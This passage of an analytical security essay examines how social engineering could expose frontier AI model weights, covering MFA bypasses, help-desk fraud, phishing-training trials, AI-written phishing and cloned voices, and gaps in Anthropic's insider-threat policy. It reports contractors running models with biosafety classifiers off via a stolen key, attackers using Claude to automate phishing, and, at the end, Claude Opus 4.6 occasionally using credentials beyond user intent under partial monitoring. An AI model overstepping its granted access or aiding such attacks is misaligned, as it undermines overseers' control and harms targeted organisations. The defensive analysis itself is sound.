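
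Even so, Cloudflare's explanation is hard to dispute. The logs recorded login attempts that used the correct password and failed only because the attackers could not produce the second factor. A quick response might not have been enough by itself, since a relay attack takes moments. Cloudflare was suspending accounts as it found them, but it did not finish resetting the stolen passwords until 47 minutes after the first reports.

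Twilio was also compromised by phone, as Twitter had been. On June 29, about two weeks before the text messages began, a caller tricked a Twilio employee into giving up a login and used it to see some customers' contact details. Twilio removed the intruder within 12 hours and later concluded that the same attackers were probably responsible for both incidents. It announced only after the second incident that it was giving security keys to all employees.

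### Weaker ways into the same account

A security key protects against phishing only if the site requires it. Many sites let users who don't have their key at hand log in with a text or app code instead, which an attacker can collect through a fake login page. NIST's middle level of login security requires sites to offer a phishing-resistant method, but only its highest level removes the fallback by requiring people to use one.

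Older software can open a similar gap. In early 2026, an attacker bypassed a company's second factor by setting up the email program Outlook to connect directly to the company's mail server (Help Net Security, *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools*, 2026).

The remedy is to turn off the weaker ways of logging in. Cisco Talos (2026), Cisco's security research arm, recommends blocking old login protocols that can't require a second factor. CISA advises companies to list every system that doesn't support a second factor and plan its replacement. It also suggests that companies could give phishing-resistant logins to help-desk staff and system administrators first, since their accounts can unlock many others. Twitter turned off the old methods for its internal systems when it moved to security keys.

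Some passkeys synchronize between a person's devices through a cloud account. This is convenient when someone loses a phone, but an attacker who takes over the account may obtain the passkey. NIST's highest level requires a private key that cannot leave the device, which rules out synchronized passkeys. The stricter rule seems worth the inconvenience for employees who can reach something as valuable as model weights.

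### Calls to the help desk

At Twitter, the callers posed as the help desk and phoned employees. Attackers now also do the reverse, posing as an employee who has lost a phone or security key and asking the help desk to reset the login. A company needs some way to let employees back in when they lose a key, but if the help desk grants an attacker's request, the attacker can log in without the original key, however strong it was.

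The best-documented group to work this way is UNC3944, better known as Scattered Spider. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarizes the 2025 investigations of Google's security company Mandiant, describes how such groups call IT help desks to get around the second factor and then enter the online software where companies keep their data. Kutscher told CyberScoop that these calls take more time and require skill at impersonation, but called the method "extremely powerful".

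Temoshok and colleagues set out what should replace a persuasive phone call. To recover an account protected by two factors, a person needs one of the following:

- two recovery codes obtained by different routes, such as one saved on paper and one sent by email;
- one recovery code plus another login method that still works;
- a repeat of the original identity check.

If the owner of an account at the highest level originally proved their identity in person, the organization must also compare a biometric, such as a face or fingerprint, with the one it collected then. NIST does not allow voice for biometric checks, and a help-desk worker should probably not treat recognizing a colleague's voice as proof either.

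However, the guidance also lets an organization use its own methods, including a conversation with a support agent, if it has analyzed the risk and documented its choice. A company could comply and still have a help desk that a good impersonator could fool. After its breach, Twitter had employees change their passwords in front of their managers, which would be harder to fake. A company can also require a second person to approve resets of its most sensitive accounts. Giving each employee a spare key, as Twitter did, makes resets less common.

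### Registering the attacker's own device

An attacker who gets into an account once may add a device to it, so later logins look legitimate. The attackers who broke into Twilio did this to the 93 Authy accounts, and Twilio had to find and remove the extra devices.

Cisco Talos found that fraudulent device registrations rose by 178% in 2025, largely because callers tricked administrators into registering devices for them. Cisco Talos researchers discussing the same data said that attackers targeted registration by administrators three times as often as registration by users.

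In July 2026, Talos advised companies to stop employees from adding devices on their own and to make them go through the help desk. That would stop an attacker who has only a stolen password, but it gives more responsibility to help desk staff, whom attackers already prefer to call. The advice makes sense only if the help desk checks identity by something better than a phone conversation.

Under NIST's approach, a user must log in with an existing method before adding a new one. That login must be at the strongest level the account supports, or at the level of the new method if that is lower. The organization must then notify the user through a separate channel, so that the real owner of the account can object. If the new method is on another device, the code that links the two devices must expire within ten minutes.

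These rules protect accounts that already have a strong key better than accounts with only a password, where anyone who knows the password can add the first strong key. In an example from W3C that avoids this problem, the employer mails each employee a security key it has already set up and sends a temporary PIN separately, so an attacker would have to intercept both.

### Stolen sessions, device codes and malware

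After a successful login, the site gives the browser a session token, a secret that the browser sends with each later request so the employee doesn't have to log in again for every page. Anyone who copies the token can use the account until the token expires. SpyCloud (2026) wrote in a summary of Verizon's latest breach report that MFA protects only the login event.

Attackers often steal tokens with a more elaborate relay, in which the fake site sits between the employee and the real site and passes traffic both ways. Cisco Talos described in May 2025 how such sites capture the password and the token that the real site issues. A security key stops this attack because the login fails and the real site never issues a token. The key doesn't stop malicious software from copying a token from the employee's computer after a legitimate login.

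Shorter sessions limit the damage, and Twilio made its tokens refresh more often after its breach. Tying the session to the device is a stronger remedy. NIST's guidance allows the browser to prove cryptographically that it holds the session secret without sending it. If the secret stays in protected hardware, a thief who copies the browser's files can't use them to take over the session. Talos also recommends that companies admit only devices that meet their security requirements, and warns against relying on location alone.

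Device codes are a harder problem. Televisions and other devices without a proper keyboard can show a short code, which the owner enters on a normal login page using a computer or phone. In device code phishing, the attacker starts such a login and persuades an employee to enter the code. Paubox (2026) explains that the employee enters it on a genuine Microsoft page and the attacker receives a valid token. Because the page's address is correct, a security key would sign the request.

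This attack exploits the same weakness as the relay attack, because the site can confirm that the employee logged in but can't detect that somebody else requested the login. Paubox reports that researchers counted fifteen times as many of these attacks in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, though the multiple may be that large partly because the starting number was small. Talos advises companies to monitor device code logins and set rules for when to allow them. Turning them off for employees who don't need them would be simpler.

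Besides stealing tokens, malware can let an attacker act through an employee's own computer, where a session tied to the device is still valid. The false page in the Cloudflare attack was also designed to download remote-control software after an employee entered a password and code. No Cloudflare employee got as far as the download, and the company said its security software would have blocked the installation.

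Requiring a touch for each login makes it harder for malware to use a security key without the owner's knowledge, but it doesn't limit what the malware can do once the owner has logged in. Companies therefore also have to control which programs can run on employees' computers.

No login method protects against an employee who hands over access on purpose. Temoshok and colleagues say that their levels are not meant to prevent this, and that few technical controls can detect it. Security keys help when an insider is deceived, but a malicious insider can log in with their own key.

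### How often attackers use these routes

According to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), MFA can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. SOCRadar, summarizing Microsoft's data from early 2025, puts password guessing at more than 97% of those attacks, and stolen tokens, relay attacks and similar methods together at less than 3%. A second factor that stopped every guess but no relay attacks would therefore still block about 97% of attacks, so the widely repeated 99% figure doesn't show that MFA stops relay attacks.

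The figures are different for successful break-ins. Of the 2025 intrusions that Mandiant investigated, 11% began with voice phishing and 6% with email phishing. Software flaws remained the most common way in, at 32%. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports an IBM study of 602 organizations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Attackers used voice or text-message phishing in 17% of those cases and other social engineering, such as impersonating help-desk staff, in 13%.

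Telephone attacks also seem to be growing. The security company CrowdStrike detected twice as many voice-phishing intrusions in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, according to KnowBe4's *Vishing and Device Code Phishing Are Surging* (2026). Talos found attackers abusing or bypassing login checks in 65% of the cases it handled in the second quarter of 2026, up from 35% in the first quarter. The methods it lists include most of the routes described above, such as relay attacks, stolen tokens, push bombing, newly registered devices and old protocols.

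Investigators' figures overstate how often login protections fail, because companies call investigators in after something has gone wrong. An attack like the one on Cloudflare, which was stopped at the login page, would rarely appear in their data. The percentages also don't show how many victims required security keys. Talos's main recommendation is still to move from text codes and phone prompts to keys, which suggests that many did not.

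Microsoft (2026) still lists phishing-resistant logins and passkeys among the best safeguards, along with strict control of privileged access. Talos noted in 2025 that companies had been slow to adopt them.

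## Can training make staff resist deception, and has AI made deception easier?

Training is supposed to stop employees from believing a deceptive caller, while a security key protects them even if they do. Much of the advice after the 2020 attack called for more training. On July 30, Twitter promised to "continue to organize ongoing company-wide phishing exercises", which suggests that it had run them before the attack. A summary in the National Law Review listed workforce training among the main lessons of the New York regulator's report, and Cooley called regular training "critical".

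In a phishing exercise, a company sends its staff harmless imitations of phishing emails and records who falls for them. Many companies add embedded training, in which an employee who clicks lands on a page explaining the mistake. Researchers have tested this training with control groups in several large workplaces and found only small benefits.

### Large trials of phishing training

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center, through eight months of exercises in 2023. Every month, each employee received one of ten fake phishing emails. The medical center randomly divided its staff into five groups. Employees who clicked saw a different kind of training page in each of four groups, and only an error message in the fifth.

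On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. The share of staff who had clicked at least once rose from about 10% at the end of the first month to 56% by the end of the study.

Staff also had to take a yearly online security course. Those who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

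One reason for the small effect is that few employees read the training pages. Over half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and employees completed the training in only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email. Careful people may be more likely to finish a lesson, but Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself may have helped, because employees who completed a plain text page showed no such improvement.

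An earlier study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), found that training made employees more likely to fall for phishing. Over 15 months, a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT services sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees. Half of them saw a training page whenever they fell for one. The study counted clicks separately from "dangerous actions", such as entering a login on the fake site. The half with training took 2,730 dangerous actions, 27% more than the 2,155 taken by the half without.

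The researchers suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire after the experiment, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative. A simpler measure, a warning banner the company put on top of the fake emails, worked much better and reduced dangerous actions by about two-thirds.

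A follow-up by some of the same researchers had results more favorable to training. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tested 4,554 employees of a Swiss company with three fake emails over six weeks. Among employees who submitted a login at least once, 7.9% of the control group did so all three times, compared with 0.7% of those who received embedded training. These percentages represent only about ten people in the control group and one in the training group.

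Another group in that study got no training page, only an email after a first failure warning that a second would mean mandatory training. They submitted logins about as rarely as the trained group, so the researchers concluded that the benefit came from the reminder rather than the lesson. This would also explain why people improved without reading the page.

Companies that sell training often report better results. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun pointed out that the industry did not back its claims of improvement with controlled experiments. Without a control group, a company can't tell whether its staff have learned something or the latest email was easier to spot. At UC San Diego Health, for example, switching from the vacation email to the password email would have looked like a large improvement.

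### A click is not a stolen login

The San Diego trial counted only clicks. A click can be enough for an attacker if the page installs malicious software, but the Twitter attackers needed employees to enter their logins and then help with the second factor. Some people who click will notice something wrong and stop before giving up their login.

The share of people who click but go no further varies a great deal. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analyzed 17 phishing exercises that a US university ran on 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.5% of the emails, but in the exercises that tracked logins, they submitted a login only 3% of the time. In the 15-month company study, by contrast, there were 73 dangerous actions for every 100 clicks. That ratio is somewhat too high because the company couldn't detect people who opened a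 malicious attachment and went no further. Both studies may also overstate the damage, since some employees type in a false password on purpose.

None of these trials used phone calls, and their participants had little in common with the staff of an AI laboratory. Lain and colleagues were unsure whether their results would apply to software companies. In their study, office workers who used computers all day fell for fewer emails than shop staff who mostly used a single program. Laboratory staff may therefore do better than these averages, but the difference would matter only if it were very large.

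### Why a low failure rate is not enough

An attacker usually needs to fool only one employee. Suppose the attacker tries n employees, and each has the same probability p of being fooled, independently of the others. Each employee resists with probability 1 − p, so all n resist with probability (1 − p)^n. The attacker therefore fools at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance of fooling each employee | 5 employees tried | 20 employees tried | 100 employees tried |
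|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

Most companies would consider their staff well trained if only 5% of employees fell for a fraudulent call. But an attacker who phones 20 of those employees still has about a two in three chance of fooling at least one. To keep that chance below 5%, each employee would have to fall for no more than about one call in 390.

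The formula also shows that a modest training effect only slightly reduces the attacker's chance of success. If training lowers the failure rate from 10% to 8.3%, a fall as large as the average one in San Diego, the chance of fooling at least one of 20 targets drops from 88% to 82%.

Nobody can work out p for the Twitter attack, because how many employees the attackers targeted is not public. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but in practice they aren't, for two reasons.

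First, employees who receive the same story tend to fall for it together. If half of all pretexts fooled 1% of people and the other half fooled 9%, the average would still be 5%. An attacker who picked one at random and tried it on 20 people would succeed 18% of the time with a weak pretext and 85% of the time with a strong one. The overall success rate would be about 52%, less than the 64% in the table. But once attackers find a story that works, they can use it on everyone else, as Twitter's callers did with the VPN problem.

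Second, employees can warn each other, which is the best argument for training. If the first person to become suspicious reports it and the company quickly passes the warning on, the next person is much harder to fool.

### What staff reports can do

In the 15-month study, Lain and colleagues also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimated that if an attacker emailed 100 people at a company of 1,000, the company would receive between 8 and 25 reports, very probably including one in the first five minutes.

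Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months. About 68% of their reports were accurate, and software sorted out most of the rest, leaving the IT department to check roughly one and a half emails a day from over 21,000 staff. In the last five months, the reports also pointed to 252 real, large-scale phishing campaigns that had got through the company's filters.

For this to work, only one employee needs to spot the attack, as long as the security team reacts. Phone attacks should leave more time for this than mass emails, because a caller can talk to only one person at a time. In the example of 20 employees who each have a 5% chance of being fooled, a warning that ends the attack after five calls cuts the attacker's chance of success from 64% to 23%.

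Employees at both Twitter and Cloudflare reported the attacks, but only Cloudflare, which required security keys, kept the attackers out. Reports are therefore useful only if the company can act on them at once, by suspending logins as well as sending warnings, and if another defense blocks the attackers in the meantime.

Training seems more useful when it teaches people to report. Hydari and colleagues found that employees who clicked in one exercise became up to seven percentage points more likely to click in the next. This effect largely disappeared when the page shown after the click urged people to report. Lain and colleagues found that employees reported more after hearing that an earlier report had been right. In the Swiss follow-up, promising a box of chocolates for a correct report made no observable difference.

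People who have just been fooled are the least likely to report an attack. In the 15-month study, only 6% of employees who fell for a fake email and saw no training page reported it right away. Their reports are the most valuable, because they identify which login the attacker now has. A company that punishes staff for failing exercises probably gets even fewer.

### Phishing emails written by language models

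Spear-phishing used to take time because someone had to research each target and write a convincing message, but language models can do both. Early measurements of how well they do this are out of date because newer models have long surpassed the ones tested.

In one early experiment with 112 participants, up to 44% clicked on emails written by OpenAI's GPT-4, while up to 79% clicked on emails written by people using psychological manipulation. That gap had closed by late 2024, when *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared four kinds of email on 101 people and reported that an automated tool did as well as human experts. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates, so it doesn't test newer models.

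In a later and much larger field experiment, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent emails to 7,741 staff of a German university (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026). Their software searched the web for each email address, used language models to summarize the results, and generated a personalized message. A phishing researcher wrote another 100 personalized emails by hand, using the same kind of information.

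| Kind of email | Clicks in Heiding and colleagues (2024) | Clicks in Czybik and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 12% | 4.1% written by a person, 3.7% by AI |
| Personalized by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalized by AI with human help | 56% | Not tested |
| Personalized by a person | 54% | 24.2% |

Both studies counted how many people clicked, not how many gave up their login details. The university's rates were probably lower partly because it had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming. But it also let the emails past its spam filter, which a real attacker couldn't count on.

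Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalization almost triples the click rate, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Everyone who received a personalized email had some information about them online, while most people in the generic groups had none. Among people with such information online, generic emails had click rates of 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the subgroup. Personalization still raised the click rate, but perhaps by less than a factor of three.

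The experiment shows more clearly that AI makes personalized emails easier to produce. Generating them for all 3,310 people in the AI group would cost about $150, while the researcher needed seven minutes to write each one by hand. This difference matters most to criminals who want to reach thousands of people. An attacker targeting a few dozen laboratory employees can spend seven minutes on each, and the handwritten emails worked more than twice as well, although that result is based on only 24 clicks.

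Human writers may not keep their advantage. Czybik and colleagues used freely available models that they could run on their own machines, did not try to find the best ones, and call their result a conservative lower bound. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and there is no obvious reason why writing a plausible work email should be an exception.

More information about a target did not always help the attacker. The people with the most material online clicked on only 6.3% of the AI-personalized emails, about half the rate of the others. They may have been more wary, or the models may have used long profiles poorly. AI researchers also tend to have a lot about them online, but this result is not enough to conclude that it protects them.

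Francia, Hansen and colleagues offer one explanation for this pattern in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026). They showed 180 US workers AI-written phishing emails with four levels of detail, from just the name of the workplace to a coworker and a shared project. With each additional level, the odds that people said they would click rose by 28%. But details that were wrong or out of place made people suspicious. The participants knew the emails were fake and only stated what they would do, so the study is better evidence of what seems convincing than of how people behave at work.

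In the same study, as the emails became more personal, participants who would not have clicked became less likely to report the message and more likely to delete it. This smaller finding could matter more for defense, because if real employees do the same, better-targeted emails will fool more people and leave security teams with fewer reports of an attack.

Attackers already use AI this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently linked to Russian intelligence, that used Claude to automate much of its espionage. AI-driven workflows set up the web addresses and servers, sent the phishing emails and watched for victims, while a person intervened mainly to refine the instructions. The group got in mainly through device code phishing, which works even against security keys. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organizations, mostly in government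 and defense. The case shows that capable attackers find automation worthwhile, but not how many recipients the emails fooled.

### Cloned voices and automated calls

Twitter's attackers made their calls themselves. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) point out that the need for human callers used to limit phone phishing, and that synthetic voices combined with language models loosen that limit. Calls are also harder to filter. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) quotes Mandiant's view that live attacks are "significantly more resilient against automated technical controls" than email. The warning banners that worked well in the 15-month study have no simple equivalent on a phone call.

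Researchers had automated such calls by 2024. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested an AI caller on 240 people who played the part of a company secretary and held invented secrets, such as a password. The AI got a secret out of 124 (52%). Among the 60 people who had no warning, 46 (77%) gave one up, compared with 78 (43%) of the other 180. So warnings seem to help, but not enough. Real employees might be more careful, since they have more to lose than people in a role-play.

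An attacker can also copy a particular person's voice. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. They recognized AI voices as artificial only about 60% of the time, not far above guessing. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people who heard the openings of scam calls did worse than chance at telling real voices from artificial ones, though the sample was very small and the clips lasted only 10 to 15 seconds.

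These studies don't settle whether a voice clone would fool a close colleague. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, published in September 2025, notes that its listeners didn't know the speakers, and that people remember the voices of friends and partners much better. A clone might therefore work best when it imitates someone the employee has heard but doesn't know well, such as a senior manager. The Twitter attackers didn't need to imitate a particular person's voice, because employees had no reason to know what the IT help desk staff sounded like.

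In TechNewsWorld's *Researchers Mount Vishing Attacks With Real-Time Voice Cloning*, the security firm NCC Group reports that it cloned voices in real time during test attacks on real organizations and obtained confidential information. This is good evidence that the method can work, but it doesn't show how often it works or whether the same callers would have failed with their own voices. NCC Group also has a commercial interest in demand for such tests.

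Training people to hear the difference between real and artificial voices looks unpromising so far. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, published in March 2026, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial voices but did not make them any better at identifying the voices. The researchers hope that more specialized training could exploit those brain responses. For now, it makes more sense to teach employees a rule that doesn't require them to recognize a fake voice, such as hanging up and calling back on a number from the company directory. This rule works equally well against cloned voices and human impostors, and it would have exposed the callers at Twitter.

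## Who can reach model weights, and how do they differ from Twitter's support staff?

The attackers who phoned Twitter's staff had a fairly uniform group of targets. The 1,000 to 1,500 employees and contractors who oversaw user accounts did similar work with the same internal tools, and a story about a faulty VPN was plausible to nearly all of them. The group that can reach a frontier model's weights is more mixed. It includes researchers, engineers who run the computing clusters, security staff, employees of the cloud companies that host the model, and AI agents working with an employee's permissions.

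### How the two groups compare

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, mentions a "relatively small number" of employees who might be capable of stealing a model. It does not give their number, pay or turnover. The phrase suggests a smaller group than Twitter's support staff, unless it also includes staff at cloud companies.

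| | Twitter's account staff, 2020 | People who can reach a laboratory's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Answering support requests, reviewing content | Training, studying, running and securing models |
| Means of access | Support tools with set functions | Code, command lines and cloud accounts |
| What one person could affect | User accounts, one after another | Potentially a whole model at once |
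| Technical skill | Probably varied, since the job didn't require programming | Mostly high |
| Public visibility | Low, apart from profiles on sites like LinkedIn | Often high, through papers, talks and published code |

A support tool offers a fixed set of actions, such as resetting a password, and its designers can restrict or log each one. An engineer with a command line on a computing cluster can do anything the cluster's permissions allow, including things nobody planned for.

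Laboratories can limit who can reach model weights. In a history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) lists non-binding plans from October 2024 to give staff different clearance levels, build research tools that don't require direct access to the weights, and replace standing high-level access with temporary grants. If a laboratory carries out these plans, most of its technical staff will have no access to the weights at any given moment, but some will be able to request it.

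High pay protects mainly against bribery. A highly paid researcher has less reason to sell access than an outsourced support worker does, but a good salary doesn't protect against a caller who tricks the researcher. Turnover matters more for deception, because new employees don't yet know who normally contacts them or how the company handles a lost login. Fast growth at a laboratory has the same effect, since it also brings in many new employees.

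Security staff also belong to the privileged group, because they maintain the systems that keep everyone else out. Security and related roles made up 5.2% of Anthropic's employees in May 2025.

### Basic and sophisticated insiders

That figure comes from Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes a stricter package of safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's term and does not correspond to RAND's SL3. The security half of the package is meant to make the company "highly protected" against most attackers trying to steal weights, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees.

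A footnote then splits the employees into two groups:

- A **basic** insider has neither standing nor temporary access to systems that process model weights.
- A **sophisticated** insider has standing access to those systems or can request temporary access.

Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders. It put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with any insider whom a state has compromised.

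The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition is based on access, not skill. A junior engineer who is allowed to request an hour on the right cluster counts as a sophisticated insider, while a highly skilled hacker in the finance department counts as a basic one.

Anthropic made this change on May 14, 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It explained that the weapons risks behind ASL-3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to lead to that. The few employees who could steal a model therefore made little difference to the risk. For AI that automates AI research, the company worried mainly about sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require stolen weights.

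This reasoning is more persuasive about dishonest employees than about deceived ones. Perhaps very few people with access would steal a model, but an attacker can try to fool any of them, however honest. The explanation also leaves out what happens after a theft. If a single thief posts the weights online, anyone with the hardware can run the model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic said it was worried about.

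The current policy, in force since July 2026, no longer contains the two definitions. It commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections and leaves the details to periodic Risk Reports. In 2025, Anthropic had said that protection against sophisticated insiders was unnecessary. In the first Risk Report, from February 2026, it still kept them out of scope, but gave the reason that defending against them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

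The second Risk Report, published on August 14, kept the exclusion. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary, Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) objected that Anthropic was still taking only ASL-3 precautions although it now had an internal model more capable than any it had released. The objection has force because the 2025 argument depended on what models could do at the time.

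Anthropic's policy recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry once AI can automate AI research. Developers would need to make a strong case that even malicious employees with the widest access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. The restrictions would extend to the chief executive. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own.

### When a criminal uses a sophisticated insider's login

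The footnote classifies employees by their access, while the rest of the standard classifies attackers by who they are. The standard therefore doesn't make clear whether it covers an attack through a deceived insider, since the attacker may be an ordinary criminal, whom it covers, using the login of someone it excludes.

| Who is behind the attack | Whose access they use | Does ASL-3 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
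| A dishonest employee | Their own, with no route to the weights | Yes |
| A dishonest employee | Their own, with a route to the weights | No |
| Ordinary criminals | A deceived employee's, with no route to the weights | Yes |
| Ordinary criminals | A deceived employee's, with a route to the weights | Apparently yes, but the footnote doesn't address it |
| A state program that targets Anthropic | Any employee's | No |

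The standard seems to cover the fourth case, in which criminals have captured a useful login. Anthropic lists phishing for credentials among the attacks it considered, and says that requiring a second person's approval makes a compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights. Neither statement would make much sense if the standard did not cover such criminals.

It is less clear whether Anthropic can deliver this protection, though some of its controls can block someone using a stolen login. In February 2026 the company said that only approved, company-managed devices could log in to systems containing weights, and that sensitive operations failed if the request came from an unapproved network location. An attacker who obtained a password and a code by phone, as at Twitter, would fail both checks.

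An attacker who controls the employee's own laptop would pass these checks, because the requests would come from the right device in the right place. The laboratory would then face something very close to a sophisticated insider, which is the threat it says it can't yet handle. Critics of the May 2025 change similarly argued that organized criminals routinely hack an insider and use that person's access, so a company can hardly be highly protected from them if it isn't protected from its insiders. This slightly overstates the case, since a real insider also has knowledge of the systems and the trust of colleagues, which a criminal using the laptop would lack. But the exclusion still leaves a gap in the part of the standard that matters most for an attack like the one on Twitter.

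### Staff at the cloud companies

Anthropic offers Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those companies' data centers presumably hold working copies of the weights. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Microsoft in November 2025, a critic argued publicly that these arrangements put it in breach of its own standard. The argument has four steps:

1. ASL-3 promises protection against corporate espionage teams, and makes no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
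2. If a senior executive at one of those companies approved it, such a team could get almost unlimited physical access to machines running Claude.
3. A competent team with that much physical access could extract the weights.
4. Anthropic is therefore not protected against a kind of attacker it has promised to stop.

The critic thought such a theft was unlikely, estimating about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within the next year. They did not call Anthropic's choice reckless, but objected that a company should follow its safety policy as written.

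People at Anthropic replied that the May 2025 change had already put this threat out of scope, because staff at a cloud partner with access to the weights count as insiders. The standard's wording makes that hard to accept, because the footnote about basic and sophisticated insiders is attached to the phrase "internal employees", and the standard deals separately with third-party partners, who must have their own insider protections.

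The meaning of "access" was also a problem for the reply. The footnote refers to access to systems that process weights, which could include anyone able to reach the machines in a data center. On that reading, the critic estimated, there were 2,000 to 3,000 sophisticated insiders, while readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. An Anthropic employee answered that they had understood "access" to mean authorization to access the weights themselves, and did not know why the footnote was worded differently. They doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had such authorization. But if the exclusion applies only to authorized people, it doesn't cover an unauthorized data-center team that breaks in, so the critic's original objection still applies.

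Others disputed the third step. Amazon's Nitro servers, for example, give the company's staff, of any rank, no technical means of reading customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critic replied that people who can physically tamper with hardware have a long history of defeating its protections. They added that Anthropic had itself published a paper on what data centers would need to resist such tampering, which implied that current ones fell short.

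Another disagreement was over whether a cloud company would have a motive to steal a customer's model. One side argued that a company caught doing so would face criminal charges and lose the trust its business depends on. The critic replied that Volkswagen had taken an enormous risk for a smaller gain when it cheated on emissions tests.

The critic has the stronger argument about the wording. The practical danger is harder to judge from outside, but for social engineering it is probably smaller than the dispute suggests. The scenario requires a company's leadership to turn its own data centers against a customer. A caller who deceives one technician gains only that technician's access, and a system like Nitro is designed to keep technicians from seeing customers' data. Twitter's support staff had no such barrier because their job required access to users' accounts.

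### Contractors who obtained an API key

Outside workers have also misused systems closer to the models. In April 2026, someone outside the company alerted Anthropic to a problem on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a secret code that a program uses to prove it may access a service. The company disclosed the case in the August Risk Report.

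According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors used the key to run models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. The classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests were not running. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took weights or customer data.

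That April, press reports described unauthorized access to Mythos Preview through a vendor. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* relays the company's statement that it had no evidence that the incident had spread beyond the vendor's system. These reports may concern the same incident, since the model, month and route through a vendor all match.

Fortune (2026) quoted an interviewee, Lindner, as concluding that if a random online group had got in, China must have done so already. That is speculation, and it blurs the distinction between using a model and possessing its weights. A person with an API key can send requests to a model, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can record the requests, add filters and cancel the key, as Anthropic did. The developer can do none of this against someone who has the weights.

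Someone who uses a model heavily can still get part of what a thief would want through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training another model to imitate them. Anthropic counts distillation as successful only if it involves roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the imitating model measurably better at high-risk tasks. thezvi considered distillation the most worrying possible use of the stolen key. But the result is a different model with some of the original's abilities, and whoever makes it has to pay for the training.

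As in Twitter's case, the company gave access to people outside its own workforce. About 50,000 people worked on Anthropic's feedback platforms, and only the vendors had vetted them. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a dangerous person could probably have got a job at one of those vendors. But the contractors who took the key knowingly exploited a software flaw, so the case is little evidence of how easily a caller could fool them. It does show that far more people may be able to use a laboratory's most restricted models than can reach the weights.

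### Software agents with an employee's permissions

AI agents now work inside laboratories, and Twitter had nothing like them in 2020. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. It needs credentials to do this, and it often uses those of the employee who started it. Anthropic's current policy uses "insiders" for both AI systems and people when it describes plans to monitor the company's AI development.

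Anthropic reported in February 2026 that only some of its coding agents ran in sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach. Very rarely, Claude Opus 4.6 used login credentials in ways the user had not intended. Anthropic had a second model check samples of the agents' actions, but for most employees it guaranteed checks on only a minimum of 10% of code edits and commands.

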